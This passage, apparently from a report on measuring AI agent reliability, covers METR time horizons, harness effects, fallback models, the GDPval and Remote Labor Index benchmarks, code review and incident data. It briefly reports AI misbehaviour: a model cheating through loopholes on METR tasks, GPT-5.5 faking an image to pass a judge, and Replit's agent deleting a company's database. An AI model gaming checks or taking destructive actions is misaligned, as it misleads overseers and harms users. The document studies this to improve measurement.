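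This makes the 80% readings less certain. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is at the edge of the flat stretch. If tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard, a slight drop in a model's success rate could move its 80% horizon from 25 minutes to 5. Fithian's finding also means that some of the apparent progress from GPT-4, which had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about an hour, came from crossing a stretch where longer tasks were barely harder.

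In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that the people who set the human times are a very small and biased sample. The sampling problem may matter less than it seems. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as typical ones, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ranking of models and the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be worse, because it would change the trend.

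His first criticism matters more for reliability. METR acknowledges that very few of its tasks penalize a mistake, none involve working with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. An agent that notices a bug can usually fix it and still pass. In a job where the first wrong payment or deleted file counts as a failure, the same agent would have a shorter horizon at every success rate.

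### Above 16 hours

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it passes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to set an upper limit on the estimate. METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. With horizons doubling every four months, that interval spans more than a year of progress.

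Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model solved three of them, its success rate at that length would be 60%, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points that repeating the runs would not reduce. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Adding long tasks makes the measurement more precise. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 21 hours to 12. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the others.

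The same revision showed how much a model's time horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the November 2023 version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed. Because horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new testing software.

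Cheating also makes a new model's abilities harder to estimate. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest possible estimate, and counting them as successes gives the highest. Neither is clearly correct, because a model that used a loophole might or might not have been able to do the task without it. The two higher figures are also far beyond the task lengths at which METR trusts its measurements. Someone deciding in June whether to give Sol a two-day job could have found an estimate to support either choice.

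### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that included much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

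The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but the human times for the new set are mostly estimates. If the estimates for week-long tasks are double the true times, while the times for older, shorter tasks are accurate, the newest models will appear to have gained a doubling, or 3.6 months of progress, that never happened. Timing people on the week-long tasks would show whether the estimates are right, but each attempt would take a week.

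METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

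There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a curve like the one for software, so a buyer can learn that a new model is still weak at open-ended judgment, but not how often it will fail or how fast models are improving. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers, welcomed the move towards more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Two scores on the same day

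ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began rolling the model out. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage context, the material available to the model as a session gets longer.

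Both scores are genuine, and which one to use depends on the decision. Someone comparing Astra with another company's model should use 62.7%, because the Standard harness works the same way for all providers. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can achieve in a product that uses the same context features. If the product manages context in some other way, its results could fall between the two scores or below both.

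Astra fell 37.3 points short of a perfect score in one harness and 0.1 points short in the other. Depending on which result they saw, readers might think Astra was nearly ready for unattended work of this kind or rule it out.

Harnesses usually matter less than this, as ShellBench found for widely used products. METR found moderate differences when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Chance could explain most of these changes, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o did perform better in Vivaria.

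METR chooses a set-up that suits each model and fixes failures that come from the harness. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but a company that connects the model to its own tools in an afternoon should expect a lower success rate than METR's.

### When customers get a different system

The system that customers use may differ from the one that testers measured. METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, comes from an early version. Developers also update models after release, sometimes under the same name. On METR's original tasks, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, compared with 5.4 for the March 2023 version. On the revised tasks, the two versions were practically equal, at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell from either comparison whether the update helped.

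Testers can't always retest old models, because developers withdraw them. In January, METR re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because some were no longer available to the public. For two of the 14, METR had to keep results from its old testing software because their developer had retired them before METR switched.

A fallback model changes the system from one request to the next. A developer might use one when a safeguard blocks the main model, or when the main model is overloaded. If the share of requests that go to the fallback is *f*, then

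success rate of the service = (1 − *f*) × main model's rate + *f* × fallback's rate

Suppose the main model succeeds on 99% of tasks and the fallback on 90%, and 5% of requests go to the fallback. The service then succeeds on 98.55% of tasks, which means 45% more failures than with the main model alone. The users who notice will mostly be those whose work triggers the fallback. A biology teacher might get it every day if a safeguard flags questions about viruses, while an accountant might never get it.

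The Agents' Last Exam leaderboard excluded fallback runs from Claude Fable 5.2's score. This is fair if the aim is to measure Fable alone, but customers buy the whole service, so a score meant for them should include the nine excluded tasks.

Safeguards also limit reliability when no fallback handles the requests they block. If a filter wrongly blocks one legitimate request in 200, the service can't succeed on more than 99.5% of legitimate requests, even if the model never makes a mistake. A test with the filters turned off would miss these failures, but it would still be the right way to find out what the model could do if an attacker got past the filters.

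After a model is updated, at least some of the evidence about its reliability has to be gathered again. A company with 3,000 failure-free runs on one version can say that that version's failure rate is probably under 0.1%, but that estimate doesn't automatically apply to the next version. The old record is a reasonable starting point if the update was small, but a poor one if the change was larger. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored seven points lower than the older GPT-5.4 on Li and colleagues' business tasks.

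### The cost of repeating long tasks

A company can afford many runs of a short task. ShellBench estimates that each run costs $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra, so 300 runs of everyday errands would cost $330. If none failed, the company could rule out a failure rate above 1% on those errands.

Running the same test on week-long tasks would be a major project. Suppose an agent needs ten hours for work that takes a person 40. Three hundred runs would use 3,000 hours of agent time, though many could run at once. If checking each result took a day, one reviewer would then need more than a year of working days to check them all.

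Measuring how long people take to complete tasks also requires a lot of labor. Timing three people on each of 100 week-long tasks would take 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person, even if everyone succeeded. This helps explain why METR relies on estimates.

Testers can save money by using fewer long tasks, having a language model check the work, or breaking a long job into short stages and testing each one. Using fewer tasks widens the confidence intervals. A language model that checks the work makes its own errors, as ShellBench's judge did. Testing stages separately misses mistakes that only cause trouble later, such as a wrong assumption on Monday that spoils a report on Friday.

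At five runs a week, one reviewer could check only 35 of the 300 runs in the seven weeks for which a model typically led the Epoch index. Adding reviewers would speed up the checking.

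## Evidence from real work and deployed systems

A long piece of work is easier to check when it can be compared with a version that a professional was paid to produce. Two benchmarks from 2025 make this comparison, and they give very different impressions of the same models.

### Two tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in finance, health care, government and other large sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task provides some reference files and requests a deliverable such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet. For a published subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's deliverable with the professional's, without knowing which was which.

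*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them. One project is to produce a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom from a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. Another is to make a one-minute animated advertisement to fit a recorded voiceover. Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

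OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives the model's score on one test, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives its score on the other.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value of a task | $175 | $200 |
| What counts as success | An expert rates the work as good as a professional's, or better | The work is as good as a freelancer's, and a client would accept it |
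| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The highest automation rate so far is Claude Fable 5's 15.8% (38 of 240 projects), with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%. At launch, Manus led GPT-5 by only two projects. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months reflects both better models and a better harness, because the Center for AI Safety added a critic agent that reviews each deliverable and sends it back for revision.

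Neither headline score measures how consistently a model performs when it repeats the same task. Every automation rate on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard equals a whole number of projects out of 240, which suggests one attempt per project. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each task, but their headline figure averages those runs.

### Why the scores are so far apart

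GPT-5.5's low score on the Remote Labor Index probably isn't due to a weak harness. The Center for AI Safety ran the model in OpenAI's own Codex and gave it more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a default budget of $50.

The kind of work matters more. GDPval includes some audio, video and design files, but the Remote Labor Index relies on them much more heavily. In the launch tests, agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and houses that changed shape between views. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of these failures to agents that couldn't check their own visual and audio work. The same agents sometimes matched professionals at writing reports, editing audio and coding simple charts. GPT-5.5's 6.3% is therefore an average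 over some work it can do and a lot that it can't.

The projects' greater length is a less convincing explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall with the time a professional had needed, and if anything rose slightly, although on GDPval success fell steadily as tasks got longer. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the models still can't do it, while some coding that takes a person hours takes them minutes. METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, are therefore a poor guide to freelance work in general.

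Unclear instructions don't explain the gap either, since GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give the model everything it needs. Both scores therefore overstate how well a model would do for a client who gives vague instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client.

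The standard of success also differs. A freelance project with a missing file fails, however good the other files are. In GDPval, a flawed deliverable can still win if the expert prefers it to the professional's version. A high average score can also hide how often a model falls short of a full pass. On a leaderboard of 122 long professional tasks hosted by Snorkel AI, the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, averages 77.4% but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

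Losing a comparison can also be harmless. Patwardhan and colleagues asked another group of experts to review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's. The experts preferred GPT-5's version in about 23% of cases, roughly as expected given that experts agree with each other only 71% of the time. They most often rated the work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a rating for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

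GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and 2% were dangerous. The 61% is the relevant figure for an employer who wants the best possible document, and the 18% for one who only needs a usable draft. The 2% matters most for unattended work, and it is about 20 times the 0.1% failure rate allowed by even the looser end of the 99.9% to 99.999% reliability requirement.

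Newer GDPval results are harder to interpret because the version run by Artificial Analysis rates models against each other. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is fixed at 1600 points on the scale. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1866, and the next two models are within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error of about 26. Opus's 266-point lead over DeepSeek's model means that it should win about 82% of comparisons between the two, but doesn't show how often an employer would accept the work of either.

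A newer model can also do worse on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index but about 45 points lower on the GDPval tasks, so Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra may have stopped too early, since it took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45. The methodology lists one run of each task, so part of the drop could be chance.

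### When professionals check work that passed

Most benchmarks use automatic tests because expert graders are too expensive. Those tests can be checked in software development, where a project's maintainers decide whether to merge each pull request, or proposed change, into the main version of the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-generated changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

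If that ratio applied to a model that scored 60%, maintainers would merge its work on about 30% of the problems. The tests on SWE-bench Verified therefore pass some code that maintainers would reject, and OpenAI's audit found that some of the tests also reject correct solutions. But maintainers may reject working code for reasons that don't matter to someone writing a private script. METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on ability. Unlike a human contributor, the agents, which date from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their code after feedback.

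Automatic graders can also get worse at their job as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the files in real applications, and tuned it until its overall pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on newer models:

| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
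| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and people accepted only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's 43 passes (65%) were wrong by human standards. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge would have to open and inspect the 3D model to notice, and today's AI models are weak at using the software this requires. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help to track progress, but its pass rate doesn't measure their reliability.

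The human verdicts on the Remote Labor Index are also less certain than the evaluators' 94.4% agreement rate suggests. Nearly every deliverable failed, and two evaluators who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues audited every deliverable marked as a success, which is better evidence that the few passes were deserved. They expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes harder to judge.

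No automatic test exists for open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, so a benchmark that scored only the engineering would have counted two successes. But they made no substantial progress on the research questions, and the papers' original authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

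Two projects are far too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of failing both. The authors also knew how they had answered their own questions, which made them expert graders but may have made them less receptive to a different approach.

### More code, slightly more software

Data from companies and open-source projects can show what happens when thousands of people use AI on their own work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had set a public target of doubling their output. Their number of pull requests rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The share that colleagues merged stayed flat, as did the share that someone later reverted (undid).

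The researchers found little sign that developers were splitting the same work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Each developer's output began to rise when they started using AI, and took about nine months to double. Longer hours may have helped a little, since developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month and the share of activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%.

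A flat revert rate is mildly reassuring, but with twice as many pull requests, a team that used to revert one change a week now reverts two. Developers also often repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. The researchers had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes in their records repaired old code or new AI-written code.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, before and after they adopted three generations of AI tools. Commits, which are saved changes to the code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. On four large app marketplaces,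 the number of new apps rose moderately and total usage didn't rise.

If commits rise to 2.8 times their old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release takes more than twice as many commits as before. Some of the extra commits may repair mistakes made by the AI, but others may be smaller changes or experiments that nobody meant to release. Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, the steps that still need people and so limit output. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, developers would use only about 2.5% more of it for each hour of human work.

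The release figures are good evidence that more code doesn't mean proportionally more software, but they don't measure how often the code is wrong. Releases could grow more slowly than code because the model is unreliable and its code needs more human checking, or because companies are slow to decide what to build, even if the model is perfectly reliable.

### How review hides failures

Field data describe a model and its human reviewers together. If reviewers catch and fix a share *d* of the model's failures, then

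failure rate after review = (1 − *d*) × model's failure rate

Suppose one company's model fails on 20% of tasks and its reviewers catch 95% of the failures. Another company's model fails on 2% of tasks and its reviewers catch half. In both cases, 1% of the finished work is bad, so a study of finished work would find no difference between the models. But the first company has to fix 19 tasks in every 100, and the second has to fix one. If both companies stopped reviewing, 20% of the first company's finished work would be bad, compared with 2% of the second's.

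The flat revert rate at the company with the output target is ambiguous in the same way. The model may have been as dependable as the developers it was helping, or the developers may have discarded a lot of bad code before anyone else saw it. The model may also have improved while busier reviewers caught less.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate what review costs. A professional tries the model once, checks the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. If *w* is the share of results that are good enough, then

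expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × time by hand

The average GDPval task took 404 minutes to do by hand and 109 minutes to review. The table uses GPT-5's time of about 4.5 minutes for the last two rows.

| Model | Share good enough | Expected time | Change from working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 15% longer |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 11% shorter |
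| GPT-5.5's score, same review time | 84.9% | 174 minutes | 57% shorter |
| A perfect model | 100% | 114 minutes | 72% shorter |

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, but after review and repairs it saved only a ninth of the time. If somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each result, even a perfect model would make the job only about 3.6 times as fast. Real savings could be larger, because reviewers get quicker with practice and can often correct a draft instead of starting again. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every failure, and Patwardhan and colleagues point out that it leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

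Review takes up a growing share of the remaining time as models improve, from 30% with GPT-5 to 63% at GPT-5.5's score. Companies therefore have a stronger reason to skip review just as failures become rare enough for a tired reviewer to miss.

Some developers already skip code review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few heavy users probably caused it. Among contributors the researchers call fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before these AI tools were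 in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is so low.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned none of the code often had their AI-assisted changes merged within a day, with less scrutiny than core members received. Contributors may have checked their code carefully before submitting it, but the public record doesn't show whether they did. A merge is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct, and a merge rate can stay high because nobody reviewed the changes.

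### Incident reports and surveys

Incident reports describe failures that got past every check. When Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database, the incident showed that an agent with that access could do so and that the safeguards at the time didn't stop it. An engineer can act on a single report, for example by separating test databases from live ones, without knowing how often such deletions happen.

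A buyer who wants to know how often they happen also needs the number of times agents had the same access and deleted nothing. One deletion in 1,000 sessions would be alarming. One in ten million might be better than the record of human administrators. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

expected reports = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

If reports of agent failures double in a year, the agents may have become less reliable, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may be more interested. Dramatic failures are also much more likely to reach the public than a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, which the user may never notice.

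User surveys have a known number of respondents, but they count people instead of uses. Suppose one product fails on 1% of uses and each customer has used it 100 times. About 63% of its customers will have seen a failure (1 − 0.99^100). If another product fails on 5% of uses but each customer has used it only ten times, about 40% will have seen one (1 − 0.95^10). A survey that asked whether people had ever seen a failure would rank the less reliable product higher.

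Even a large survey doesn't show how often AI models fail. Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 people is large enough to measure precisely how common a complaint is among those who answered, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how often each person used AI, for what, and whether they recognized the failures. People who gave up on AI after a bad experience may also be less likely to answer.

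### Records that would give a failure rate

The companies that run AI systems could supply the missing numbers. For each task they would need to record:

- every attempt, including those the user abandoned or retried
- the kind of task, and how much damage a mistake could do
- the exact model version, harness and effort setting, and whether a fallback model took over
- whether the user accepted the result, edited it or did the job again
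- any later correction, refund or revert
- an independent check of a random sample of accepted results

The random check matters because users miss failures. Suppose an operator logs 10,000 tasks and users reject 800 of the results, an apparent failure rate of 8%. Experts then check 500 of the 9,200 accepted results, chosen at random, and find that ten, or 2%, are wrong. At that rate, about 184 of the accepted results would be wrong, which raises the estimated failure rate to 9.8%. With only ten errors in the sample, the true rate could be from about 9% to 11%. If users sometimes reject good work, the operator would also have to check a sample of the rejected results.

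The same records would let a company calculate separate rates for each kind of task and for checked and unchecked work, and see whether failures cluster after an update. They wouldn't measure consistency directly, because customers rarely submit exactly the same task twice. To measure it, an operator could rerun a sample of real tasks several times, with user permission and without letting the agent send messages or change live records.

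No public dataset from 2026 seems to contain all of this. Demirer and colleagues combined developers' use of AI with their commits and releases, but didn't check whether the code was correct. The study of the 802 developers recorded merges and reverts, but didn't independently check the merged code. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real Codex use calculated failure rates from deployment, but only for specific behaviors such as ignoring a warning.
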